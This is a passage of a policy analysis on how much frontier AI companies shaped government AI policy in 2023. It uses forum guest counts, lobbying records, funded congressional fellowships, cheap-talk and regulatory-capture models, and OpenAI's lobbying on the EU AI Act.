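The AI Safety Summit in November was much broader. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 120 entries: 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 from industry, 27 foreign governments and seven international organisations. The four companies account for five entries, because Google and Google DeepMind are listed separately. That is about 6% of the 86 entries from academia, civil society and industry. The companies' Frontier Model Forum has an additional entry.

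Half of the 40 industry organisations on the AI Safety Summit's attendee list had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The civil society list included two organisations known for criticising the industry, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, as well as Open Philanthropy and two of its grantees, the Center for AI Safety and RAND.

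In a list of organisations, a start-up counts as much as Microsoft. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported that Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the summit, expected only about 100 people. Most organisations therefore probably sent one person or so. It is harder to establish how much time they had with ministers. The main political result was the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of shared aims on frontier AI that 28 governments signed, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament.

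### The Senate's nine forums

The best material for counting the companies' share comes from the US Senate. Between September and December 2023, Schumer and Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine closed sessions called AI Insight Forums. Schumer thought ordinary hearings, in which senators question witnesses, would not work for AI. He wanted experts to talk to one another while senators and their staff listened.

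Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, gives a total of 165 guests. VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door* named the 22 people expected at the first forum, and Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, listed the guests at the other eight. The table below sorts all the names by employer. "Industry" covers companies of every kind, investors, consultancies and trade associations, as well as Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executives of Microsoft and Google. "Others" are mostly serving or retired public officials. The last column is a subset of the industry column.

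| Forum | Guests | Industry | Universities | Non-profits and think tanks | Unions | Others | The four companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening session | 22 | 14 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Innovation | 21 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Workforce | 15 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. High-impact uses | 16 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Elections | 18 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 16 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
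| 7. Transparency and copyright | 19 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 8. Catastrophic risk | 17 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 9. National security | 21 | 12 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **165** | **73** | **20** | **49** | **16** | **7** | **11** |

Industry had 44% of the 165 seats. Microsoft had four, Google three, and OpenAI and Anthropic two each, so the four companies together had 11, or just under 7%. Nobody came from Google DeepMind. Some of the classifications are arbitrary, since one guest ran a start-up and taught at a university, and another was a retired general attached to a think tank, but reclassifying a few such people would not change the totals much. Miller counted 44 people from industry among the 108 guests at the first six forums, which matches the table.

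Critics of the forums focused on the first one, with some reason. Miller says that about 60% of its guests were well-known figures from large technology companies. Ten of the 22 (45%) worked for a technology company at the time. Including Gates and Schmidt raises the share to 55%, and adding the heads of two trade associations, for aerospace and film, raises it to 64%. The other eight guests came from unions, non-profits or universities, so Lazzaro goes too far in writing that the session consisted only of powerful technology executives. Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) quotes a speech in which Schumer called the group "balanced and diverse", which is generous given that it included only one academic.

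The later sessions were more mixed. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who spoke at the fourth, told Miller that she had been unhappy with the first forum's balance but was glad that the later ones had "more diverse voices". The main exception was the national security forum, where more than half of the guests came from industry, mainly from defence and technology firms. Miller judged it perhaps the least balanced of the nine.

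OpenAI and Anthropic each sent someone to only two of the Senate's AI forums, the opening session and the eighth, on catastrophic risk. When the seventh forum discussed whether AI companies could train their models on news articles without permission, the head of a journalists' union complained about OpenAI by name, but nobody from OpenAI was on the guest list. The companies that officials called "frontier" were therefore minor participants in most of the Senate's AI discussions.

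### Meeting registers and visitor logs

Comparable figures for Brussels suggest that officials there heard a much less balanced range of views. They come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying. Its *Byte by byte* (2023) argued that technology giants had "privileged and disproportionate access" to senior policymakers in the last stage of negotiations on the AI Act. The group found that 86% of high-level European Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, a figure it repeated in *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023). For members of the European Parliament, the share was 66%, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023).

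These percentages cover industry in general, including European developers such as the French company Mistral, which opened a lobbying office that summer, and do not isolate OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The Commission figure also leaves out the more junior officials who do much of the drafting. The group has an obvious point of view, but that is no reason to think it miscounted. Officials writing a law about products will naturally meet the people who make them, so the Parliament's rise of 10 percentage points in the year that ChatGPT changed the negotiations is probably more informative than the high level in either institution. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the group made a similar complaint about the code of practice that followed the Act.

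White House visitor logs are of limited use for measuring how much advice on AI the companies gave. The White House's *Visitor Logs* contain 843,216 entries for 2023, most of them for people who did not come to talk about AI. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, found that Brad Smith of Microsoft had visited Biden's White House dozens of times. Microsoft also sells software to the government and deals with it on cybersecurity, so not all of those visits can count as advice on AI. Elon Musk went once, on the day of the first Senate forum, and discussed AI with senior aides, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk only visited White House once during Biden term* (2024). Fortune learned the subject of his visit from a White House official rather than from the logs.

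British departments publish lists of their ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with a few words on the purpose. Counting the 2023 meetings on AI by sector would give the closest British equivalent to the Brussels figures, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

### Seats and influence

More than 65 senators, about two-thirds of the Senate, came to the first forum. Attendance then fell sharply. Apart from the four hosts, Miller lists 11 senators across the two forums on 8 November, two at the forum on catastrophic risk, and five at the one on national security. The first forum, which had the most people from the four companies, therefore also had by far the largest audience of senators. A total that treats all 165 seats alike does not show this.

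The companies' real share was not necessarily much higher than 7%. Senators who were not hosting could not speak or ask questions at the first forum, and Axios expected any substantive work to happen later, among the staff of key committee members. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, said she had expected nothing and "learned a lot", but others feared that the forum would achieve nothing. Staff kept attending after the senators had stopped. Mike Capps, the head of the AI company Howso, told Lazzaro he saw around 80 congressional staff taking notes at the seventh forum. If those aides went on to draft bills, a union lawyer or a Duke professor speaking to them in November may have had a more useful audience than Altman did in September.

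Speaking time was also uneven. At the fourth forum, 16 guests shared two hours. Several told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a controversial facial recognition company, got a notable amount of the speaking time. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, said she never had time to raise her hand again to discuss lending. Schumer opened the national security forum by directing the first few questions to Schmidt. He began the forum on catastrophic risk by asking all 17 guests for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that advanced AI would end in disaster, and gave each 30 seconds or less.

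Russell, who had advised the European Commission, attended that forum. He told Miller that the people who put the probability at zero were almost exactly those with "a financial interest in the matter". This is the account of one participant with strong views, but it is a reason not to treat industry as a single lobby. Investors and start-up founders had their own reasons to play down the danger, regardless of what OpenAI and Anthropic were saying about it.

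Outsiders can check very little of this, because the forums were closed to the press and the public. Senator Chuck Schumer's office published the guests' statements in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, but the discussion stayed private. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and former White House adviser, told VentureBeat that people speak more directly in private, but "there's no accountability for what's said."

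### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023, a month after the first forum, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described another group of advisers, who worked in senators' own offices rather than attending as invited guests. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that started with a $2.9 million grant, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay people who work in government in this way.

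Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the three senators who ran the forums with Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Photographs show at least two of the fellows at the first forum. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired Altman's hearing and had since proposed a licensing regime, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Altman spent an evening with House members, whereas a fellow could advise a senator the next morning on whether Altman's claims were true, and might still be there when someone drafted the bill. Open Philanthropy's website said that fellows would take part in "drafting legislation". This access makes Politico's account plausible even though the fellows were few and mostly unknown.

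Think tanks also gave officials ideas about AI policy. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and it had given CSET $97 million, starting before its launch in 2019. In April, about four weeks before Altman proposed licensing to the Senate, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed members of a network of policy groups a detailed plan for licensing AI. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Some aides therefore had a think tank's written plan before they heard the idea from a company, which seriously weakens any claim that officials got their ideas mainly from company staff.

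Politico's critics of the network thought that the think tanks and the companies were hardly separate. Open Philanthropy is closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good, and parts of which give high priority to preventing human extinction. The movement also had followers in senior jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The financial and personal ties were close:

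- **OpenAI:** Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017. A year earlier, Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company run by Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz.
- **Anthropic:** Moskovitz took part in its $124 million funding round in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, was one of its four board members. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

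Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was inserting its own staff into Congress and called this a conflict of interest. Deborah Raji, the only academic at the first forum, worried that the network would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms AI was already causing, and that licensing would protect the largest companies.

Open Philanthropy and Horizon rejected most of this. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He said it had received no shares for its grant to OpenAI and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment into his philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and so help their smaller rivals.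 Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said the programme did not pursue particular policies, select applicants for their views on long-term risk, or direct fellows to particular offices.

The claim about selection fits poorly with an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, which said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although the document also said that it valued "ideological diversity". Moskovitz's promise addresses the suspicion that he wanted to make money, but not Raji's complaint about the choice of risks, which would apply equally to a funder with no investments. However, the number of fellows overstates how much they worked on AI rules. Young's office said that its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had largely worked on a law about computer chips.

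The network and the companies also did not push a single policy. Altman and Alstott wanted licensing, as did Matheny, who was RAND's chief executive and an Anthropic trustee. But Anthropic's Clark had publicly opposed it in June because it "looks like picking winners". The companies therefore had no shared position on licensing for the fellows to carry out.

The main weakness in Politico's account, as with the guest lists, is that it shows the means of influence but not the results. Its reporter documented salaries, placements and friendships, but no passage in a bill that a fellow had written to suit a funder. A second Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, added a critic's judgement that the money for AI fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided", but this doesn't show what the money achieved either. The evidence supports the narrower claim that in the offices leading the Senate's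 work on AI, people paid by a foundation worried about catastrophic risk had more regular access than anyone from a frontier company.

Zwetsloot said that government offices would ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbying did not overpower them. On the strict definition, most Horizon fellows were independent experts, because the foundation that paid them did not develop AI. The definition fits less well when a fellow had just left OpenAI, or when a foundation's staff sat on Anthropic's board.

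### Where "mainly" holds

The claim that officials relied mainly on the companies is accurate for the small meetings with national leaders in May 2023. Everyone from outside government at the White House meeting on 4 May and the Downing Street meeting on 24 May ran a company that either built frontier AI or owned a laboratory that did. The White House had heard the companies' views on testing, openness and security before Biden and Harris met researchers and campaigners that summer. The claim is also accurate for questions about models that nobody outside the companies could examine.

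Congress as a whole did not get its technical advice mainly from frontier AI companies. Even if each of the 11 company guests at the Senate forums had spoken for twice as long as everyone else, they would have taken less than 13% of the time. Aides also got advice from think tanks and fellows throughout the year. In Brussels, industry probably had most of the meetings with senior officials, but the four companies' share of those meetings is unknown, so it is unproven that officials there got their advice mainly from them.

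The claim is weaker still if "company staff" means policy teams. Chief executives attended the May meetings. Of the 11 people the four companies sent to the Senate forums, only Clark and Microsoft's director of education policy, Allyson Knox, clearly had policy jobs. The rest were chief executives, researchers, or managers working on products, technology and elections. But policy staff do most of their work in ordinary meetings with aides, like the tutorials Clark had been giving for years. Nobody publishes guest lists for those meetings, so the counts almost certainly understate how much advice policy teams gave, and there is no good way to tell by how much.

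## How advice from an interested expert shifts policy

An official can learn from an adviser who has a stake in the answer, but the bigger the stake, the less the official can safely believe. Economists have worked out how much less, and their results are relevant to 2023, when officials asked companies how dangerous the companies' own models were. Companies can also affect policy without misleading anyone, by doing legislators' work for them or by winning their respect.

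### A company that wants a weaker rule

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. An adviser who knows a fact sends a message to a decision maker who doesn't. The message costs nothing to send and the decision maker cannot check it, so economists call this *cheap talk*. (Almost 40 years later, Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in one of the proofs, though the theorem itself was correct.)

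The simplest version is easy to adapt to AI. Suppose a new model's true risk is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. The official wants the rule's strictness to equal the risk, so a risk of 0.8 calls for a strictness of 0.8. The company wants a rule that is weaker by *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual rule and the one it wants, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. Nobody has measured *b* for any AI company, and the values used here are only illustrative.

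Suppose *b* = 0.2 and the official believes whatever number the company reports. If the true risk is 0.8, the company wants a rule of 0.6, so it reports 0.6. An official who realizes this will add 0.2 to every report. But then the company will report 0.4 to get the same rule, and the official will have to add more. Exact numbers therefore become useless to the official, because the company always has a reason to lower them further.

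Vaguer messages can be credible. Suppose the company says only whether the risk is in the top tenth (above 0.9). An official who believes the message picks the middle of the range it implies, which gives a strict rule of 0.95 if the company says yes and a weak rule of 0.45 if it says no. If the true risk is 0.95, the company would like a rule of 0.75, which is 0.2 away from the strict rule and 0.3 away from the weak one, so it admits that the risk is high. If the true risk is 0.85, the company would like a rule of 0.65, which is closer to the weak rule, so it truthfully says that the risk is not in the top tenth. In both cases, lying would get the company a rule further from the one it wants.

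The cut-off has to be 0.9 because a company facing that risk wants a rule of 0.7, exactly halfway between 0.45 and 0.95. With more than two messages, the same condition has to hold at every boundary, which makes each band of risk wider than the band above it by 4*b*. Only a few such bands fit between 0 and 1. The number of distinct messages that the official can believe, *N*, is the largest whole number for which

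2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

and the official's average squared error is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is the error the official would make with *N* equal bands. The second is the extra error that arises because the company's bias makes the bands unequal. (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the widths of the bands for an adviser biased upwards, and a company that wants weaker rules simply reverses their order.)

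Without advice, the official would choose a rule of 0.5 and have an average squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. A company with *b* = 0.05 can send three believable messages, since three gives 0.6 in the first formula and four gives 1.2. These messages cut the error to 0.016. A company with *b* = 0.2 can send only two, and the error is 0.061. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the official learns nothing from the company.

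These are best-case figures. For every value of *b*, there is also a stable outcome in which the company's messages convey no information and the official ignores them. In *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) notes that economists usually focus on the most informative outcome and have some formal grounds for doing so.

The company's bias makes rules fit the risks badly. With *b* = 0.2, a model with a risk of 0.85 gets a rule of 0.45, the same as a harmless model. The bias does not make rules weaker on average, because the official allows for it, and the average rule is 0.5 with or without advice.

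The company's average loss is always the official's loss plus *b*², so both would be better off if the official had better information. A company may therefore have a selfish reason to ask for government testing, as Anthropic's Clark did in Washington and at the UN, even if it wants weaker rules than the government does.

### A crude test of the government's own

Suppose the government builds a test that shows only whether the risk is in the upper or lower half of the range. Even this very poor test reduces the official's error to 0.021, about a third of the error with advice from the company with *b* = 0.2. The test is better than the company's advice whenever *b* is above about 0.066.

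A test also makes some advice more useful. If the company with *b* = 0.05 knows the test result, it can still send two believable messages about where in that half the risk lies, and the error falls to 0.008. The company with *b* = 0.2 can't credibly add to the test result, but the official now needs its advice less.

| Source of information | What the official learns | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
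| None | Nothing | 0.083 |
| Company with *b* = 0.2 | Whether the risk is in the top tenth | 0.061 |
| Company with *b* = 0.1 | Whether the risk is in the top 30% | 0.031 |
| Crude government test | Which half the risk is in | 0.021 |
| Company with *b* = 0.05 | Which of three bands the risk is in | 0.016 |
| Crude test plus company with *b* = 0.05 | Which of four bands the risk is in | 0.008 |

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through the mirror image of the case with *b* = 0.1 and gets the same error of 0.031.

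According to Wolitzky, the official in this model can do better than cheap talk by letting the expert make the decision within a limit, which is awkward for anyone who wants officials to keep companies at a distance. Here the company could choose any rule with a strictness of at least *b*. With *b* = 0.2, the official's error would be 0.029, less than half the error with advice, because the company would use everything it knew. The rules would be too weak on average, but they would follow the risk much more closely.

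Eric Schmidt held that industry should make the rules. This is a better argument for that view than the one he gave, but it depends on two demanding conditions. First, someone has to enforce the minimum, and the voluntary commitments of July 2023 had no legal force. Second, the official has to promise not to step in afterwards. When the company picks a rule of 0.6, it reveals that the risk is 0.8, and the official will be tempted to tighten the rule. If the company expects that, it will no longer choose honestly. Even when both conditions hold, the crude test does better, with an error of 0.021.

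### A company that wants a stricter rule

Some companies may want rules that are too strict. An established developer might welcome expensive requirements that it can afford and its smaller rivals cannot. If such a company wants a rule stricter by 0.2, the same calculation applies in reverse: the official learns only whether the risk is in the *bottom* tenth, and the error is again 0.061.

How much weight an official should give a company's warning therefore depends on which way the company is biased. If a company that wants weak rules says that its model is very dangerous, the official should take the warning seriously, because the claim goes against the company's interest. The official should give little weight to the same warning from a company that wants to keep rivals out, but much more to a reassurance from that company.

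Officials in 2023 often could not tell whether a company was advising them candidly or protecting its own interests. Altman's proposal for licensing, for example, would have sounded the same whether he was giving his honest view of the risk or protecting OpenAI's lead. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, judge that companies in general now press to weaken regulation considerably more often than to extend it. That is a sensible starting assumption, but it concerns industries that already had regulators, and frontier AI had none of its own.

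### How well the model fits 2023

The assumption that officials could not check what companies told them is reasonable for questions about unreleased models or GPT-4 without its safeguards, but weak for GPT-4's everyday mistakes and biases, which outsiders could measure.

The model also assumes that the company knows the true risk. In 2023 the companies often did not, and neither did anyone else, as with biological weapons. In those cases, better incentives would not have made the companies' advice accurate.

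Squared error is a poor measure of harm if the worst outcomes are catastrophic, because it treats a rule that is too strict by 0.3 and one that is too weak by 0.3 as equally bad. An official who fears a disaster would choose stricter rules than the middle of each band, which would change the figures in the table. The general pattern that more bias means less information is more reliable than any of the numbers.

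Real advisers may also be more candid than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues report that people in laboratory versions of the game often reveal more than they would if they cared only about their payoffs. The researchers then gave the adviser's role to eight language models. Most of the time the models stated the true number plus their bias, so a listener who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number. Company staff who met the same officials month after month also had a reputation to protect, which the basic theory leaves out.

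The assumption that fits this case worst is that the official has only one adviser, since officials consulted several rival companies. In theory, competition between advisers can help a great deal. If two companies both know the risk, the official can threaten to answer any disagreement between them with a rule that both would hate, so each does best to tell the truth. Wolitzky doubts that such arrangements are robust, with good reason, because one honest mistake by either company would trigger the punishment.

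More realistic models are less encouraging. In Lu's *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (2017), advisers may misjudge the facts, and the decision maker gets only partial information. The decision maker does best by consulting advisers with small, opposing biases. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) finds that a decision maker cannot learn the whole truth, no matter how many advisers they consult.

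The number of companies advising officials is therefore a poor guide to how much the officials could learn, especially when two of the companies shared a financial interest, as OpenAI and Microsoft did. By Lu's standard, officials could learn more from the Senate hearing on 16 May than from the dinner for House members the night before, because at the hearing Montgomery of IBM opposed the agency that Altman wanted. Her opposition helped even though IBM had its own interests.

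Policy also has more than one dimension, which can make biased advice more useful. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants only to make a sale, so the buyer learns nothing from its claim that a product is good. But the seller gains equally from selling either product, so the buyer can believe its advice about which is better. That advice raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds and benefits both sides.

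Few AI companies dislike all rules equally. One that did could give honest advice about which of two dangers is worse, but a company that trains its models on news articles has more to lose from a strict copyright rule than from a ban on helping people build biological weapons. Officials should therefore be more careful with its advice about whether copyright or biological weapons deserves their time.

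### When the regulator can learn only from the firm

In *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), the Princeton political scientist Nolan McCarty studied what happens when a regulator cannot build its own expertise, starting with finance after the crisis of 2007 and 2008. According to Moss and Carpenter, who edited the book in which the paper appeared, he argues that when a subject is complex enough, policy may favour the industry even though the regulator is honestly pursuing the public interest, because the regulator needs information that only businesses have. The result may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

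McCarty developed the idea in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In this model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency the power to regulate a firm. The firm holds most of the knowledge about the effects of different policies, and the agency can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As the subject becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants.

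Cheap talk makes rules inaccurate but not weaker on average, whereas in McCarty's model the regulator's dependence on the firm tilts rules in the firm's favour. Someone looking for capture would expect to find this tilt, but the model produces it without bribery, deception or a disloyal regulator. Moss and Carpenter conclude that an industry's gains from a complex regulation are not enough on their own to show capture.

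McCarty also found that a firm puts less effort into regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 was self-regulation of this kind, since no law required it. A government that responded to every worrying result with a new restriction might have seen fewer results the next time. Making testing compulsory would help only if the agency could judge the tests well enough to know which ones to demand.

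The model describes the British technology department in June 2023 quite well. It describes the American government, which had AI specialists at NIST, less well. Moss and Carpenter add that complexity does not always lead to regulatory capture, and cite drug approval in the United States as an exception.

*A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai, 2013), which also uses medicines as its main example, argues for putting a sceptical agency between politicians and industry. In Tai's model, a company can hide evidence but cannot fake it, and better evidence costs more to produce. If Congress approved drugs itself, a manufacturer would run trials just good enough to persuade Congress. The Food and Drug Administration is harder to convince, so the manufacturer has to run better trials, and Congress gains by leaving approval to the agency.

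In the meetings of May 2023, the heads of the companies spoke directly to national leaders, with no agency in between that could demand stronger evidence first. Tai's argument suggests that the companies therefore had less reason to produce such evidence than if they had needed to persuade a sceptical regulator. But the argument applies only if the agency can tell good evidence from bad, and in 2023 few agencies could do that for frontier AI.

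### Help and deference

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff explain lobbying without assuming that lobbyists change anyone's mind. Legislators care about many more issues than they have time for, and lobbyists offer them free labour, such as research, draft text and advice on which colleagues might agree. Legislators accept help with goals they already have, so lobbyists mostly work with their allies, which would make little sense if they were trying to convert opponents.

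Suppose a senator cares equally about licensing frontier models and about the use of AI in hiring. If a company or think tank gives her a finished plan for licensing, she can make progress on it in an afternoon, while similar progress on AI in hiring would take her staff a month. She therefore works on licensing, even though her views have not changed and she may never have heard a false statement. This help distorts which problems get attention, and the distortion is greatest where staff are most overworked.

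This theory explains much of what happened in Congress. Clark's tutorials saved aides time. Open Philanthropy's funding of fellows' salaries was a literal subsidy, though not one from a company, and a senator who wanted to license AI developers could get help from several sources. The theory explains Altman's dinner with about 60 House members less well. Most of them probably had no settled views on AI, so he could not have been helping them pursue goals they already had. Explaining AI to such legislators was hard to separate from shaping their opinions of it.

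In a 2013 essay, James Kwak, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, used the term *cultural capture* for industry influence on officials that works through identity, status and social ties instead of money. Officials are more likely to adopt the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, people they look up to, and people they know socially. Officials influenced in this way may sincerely believe that they are serving the public.

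Kwak developed the idea to explain American bank regulation before the financial crisis. A 2009 internal report for the New York Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference". When ProMarket asked Kwak whether the same thing could happen with technology companies, he thought it most likely in very technical industries that people see as the future. AI fit both descriptions in 2023, and officials could easily have seen the former White House staff who now worked for the companies as part of their own group.

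In the cheap-talk model, a deferential official behaves as if *b* were zero. If *b* were really 0.2, the official would believe the company's reports and set almost every rule 0.2 too low, lowering the average rule from 0.5 to 0.32. The average squared error would be 0.035, compared with 0.061 for an official who allowed for the bias, because the deferential official's rules would follow the risk more closely. But nearly all the mistakes would favour the company, which is much worse if weak rules do more harm than strict ones.

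Cultural capture is very hard to prove, and Kwak said that nobody can establish it for an individual decision. An official who agrees with a chief executive may have been dazzled, or may have been convinced by a good argument. Kwak also pointed out that technology companies often face other powerful interests, as they did when they fought telecoms firms over internet regulation. The Senate's forums included unions and publishers as well as AI companies, which should have made deference less likely there than at a private dinner. Interviews with policy experts offer some more direct evidence of how companies influence AI policy.

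### Hiring from the industry

*Going Into Government* (Hübert, Rezaee and Colner, 2021) shows that hiring an insider into government can reduce the industry's influence. This counters the usual complaint about the *revolving door*, the movement of staff between an industry and the government bodies that oversee it. According to that complaint, if shared backgrounds make officials deferential, hiring people from AI companies looks like a mistake.

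In this model, a policy has two parts, its political direction and its quality. Everyone wants high quality, but the government and the industry disagree about direction. A government without expertise can write only poor policies by itself, so the industry can offer a well-made one and ask for concessions on direction in return. For example, a company might offer a workable testing regime that exempts its own products. The government will concede more if the policy it could write itself would be worse.

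An insider who joins the government brings her technical knowledge. The government can then write better policy without the industry's help, so it has less reason to make concessions. This holds in the model even though the insider fully shares the industry's views and earns nothing extra by moving. She will still often take the job if her move improves the government's capacity enough, because she also values well-made policy.

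Hübert and colleagues introduce their model with a case in which the government lacked expertise. When the American government launched its health insurance website in October 2013, only 1% of the 3.7 million people who tried to register in the first week succeeded. President Obama turned to Todd Park, his chief technology officer and a former technology entrepreneur, to fix it. Hübert and colleagues think that stopping governments from hiring people like Park could increase the industry's influence, since the government would have to rely on the industry for the same knowledge.

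The whole argument depends on the assumption that the insider cannot change what the government wants. The paper states this assumption openly but makes no claim about how often it is true, and it cites studies in which regulators who came from an industry favoured that industry. In 2023 the assumption was more plausible for an engineer hired to build tests for the British taskforce than for a fellow advising a senator who had not yet formed a view on AI.

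When a government hires someone from a company, the job it gives her matters as much as who she is. If it asks only for her opinion, and she still wants rules weaker by 0.2, its error stays at 0.061 because the new adviser is as biased as the old one. If she builds even the crude test, and colleagues can check that it works, the error falls to 0.021 whatever she thinks about regulation.

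## Whether the companies captured AI policy

Frontier AI companies tried hard to influence policy in 2022 and 2023, and in Brussels they got much of what they asked for. But nobody has shown that they captured policy. Under the two-part test that Wei and colleagues use, capture also requires that the companies' influence caused a policy outcome against the public interest.

The outcome of capture can be a law, an exemption for one firm, an agency with too little money to enforce its rules, or the absence of any rules.

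Both parts of the test are hard to apply to AI. Wei and colleagues asked experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve and collected 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but experts also mentioned innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and giving communities more power. A rule that slowed the release of new models could therefore look like a success to one expert and a failure to another. It is also hard to prove that companies caused an outcome, because that requires knowing what officials would have done without the companies' involvement.

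### Too strict or too weak

People who accused AI companies of capture in 2023 often meant opposite things. Some thought the leading companies wanted strict rules, such as licensing, because they could afford to comply and smaller rivals could not. This is the older idea of capture, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971. Others thought the companies wanted weak rules or none, because rules cost money and delay products.

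A company might welcome demanding rules for the most capable models, which few rivals can build, and still resist new duties on the products it already sells. But evidence that a company tried to weaken regulation often counts against the accusation that it wanted regulation to hold back competitors, and vice versa, since a company that lobbies to lighten a law is not, at least in that jurisdiction, trying to burden its rivals with compliance work.

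Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that regulation would be weak or absent. Market competition came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted that the companies were using regulation to shut out rivals. One said that AI developers had little to protect because they had not yet made a commercial success of their products. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

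### OpenAI's white paper

The best-documented case concerns weak rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on European Commission records that TIME magazine obtained through freedom of information requests. The records cover OpenAI's dealings with EU officials starting in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out.

The draft AI Act reserved its heaviest duties, including traceability and human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. By 2022 lawmakers were considering whether general-purpose models should count as high-risk regardless of their use. Three OpenAI employees raised the matter when they first met Commission officials in Brussels that June. A Commission source told Perrigo that officials came away thinking OpenAI feared "overregulation". The source added that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

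OpenAI answered in September with a seven-page white paper, which it sent to officials at the Commission and at the Council, which represents the member governments. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, but it accepted that people could put the model to high-risk uses. The table compares three of its requests with the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 and the Act that the EU adopted in 2024.

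| OpenAI's request in 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 | The Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | A separate, shorter list of duties for "foundation models" | Separate duties for general-purpose models, with more for the most capable |
| Drop an amendment that made systems high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work | Amendment absent | Duties to label AI-generated content |
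| Exempt uses in hiring and education that only assist people, such as drafting job descriptions | Exemption for systems with no material effect on decisions | A similar exemption, except for systems that profile people |

OpenAI also wanted to make safety updates to its systems quickly, without waiting for officials to assess each one. Perrigo reported no matching change to the legislation. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, read the white paper and concluded, "They got what they asked for."

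Microsoft and Google had made a similar request, arguing that the strictest duties should fall on a company that decides to use AI for a high-risk purpose, not on the company that built the general model. If a software firm used GPT-3 to build a tool for ranking job applicants, the firm, not OpenAI, would carry those duties.

The adopted Act still requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from some of these requirements. If a model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. The Act presumes such risk when the computation used to train a model exceeds a set amount, called a *compute threshold*.

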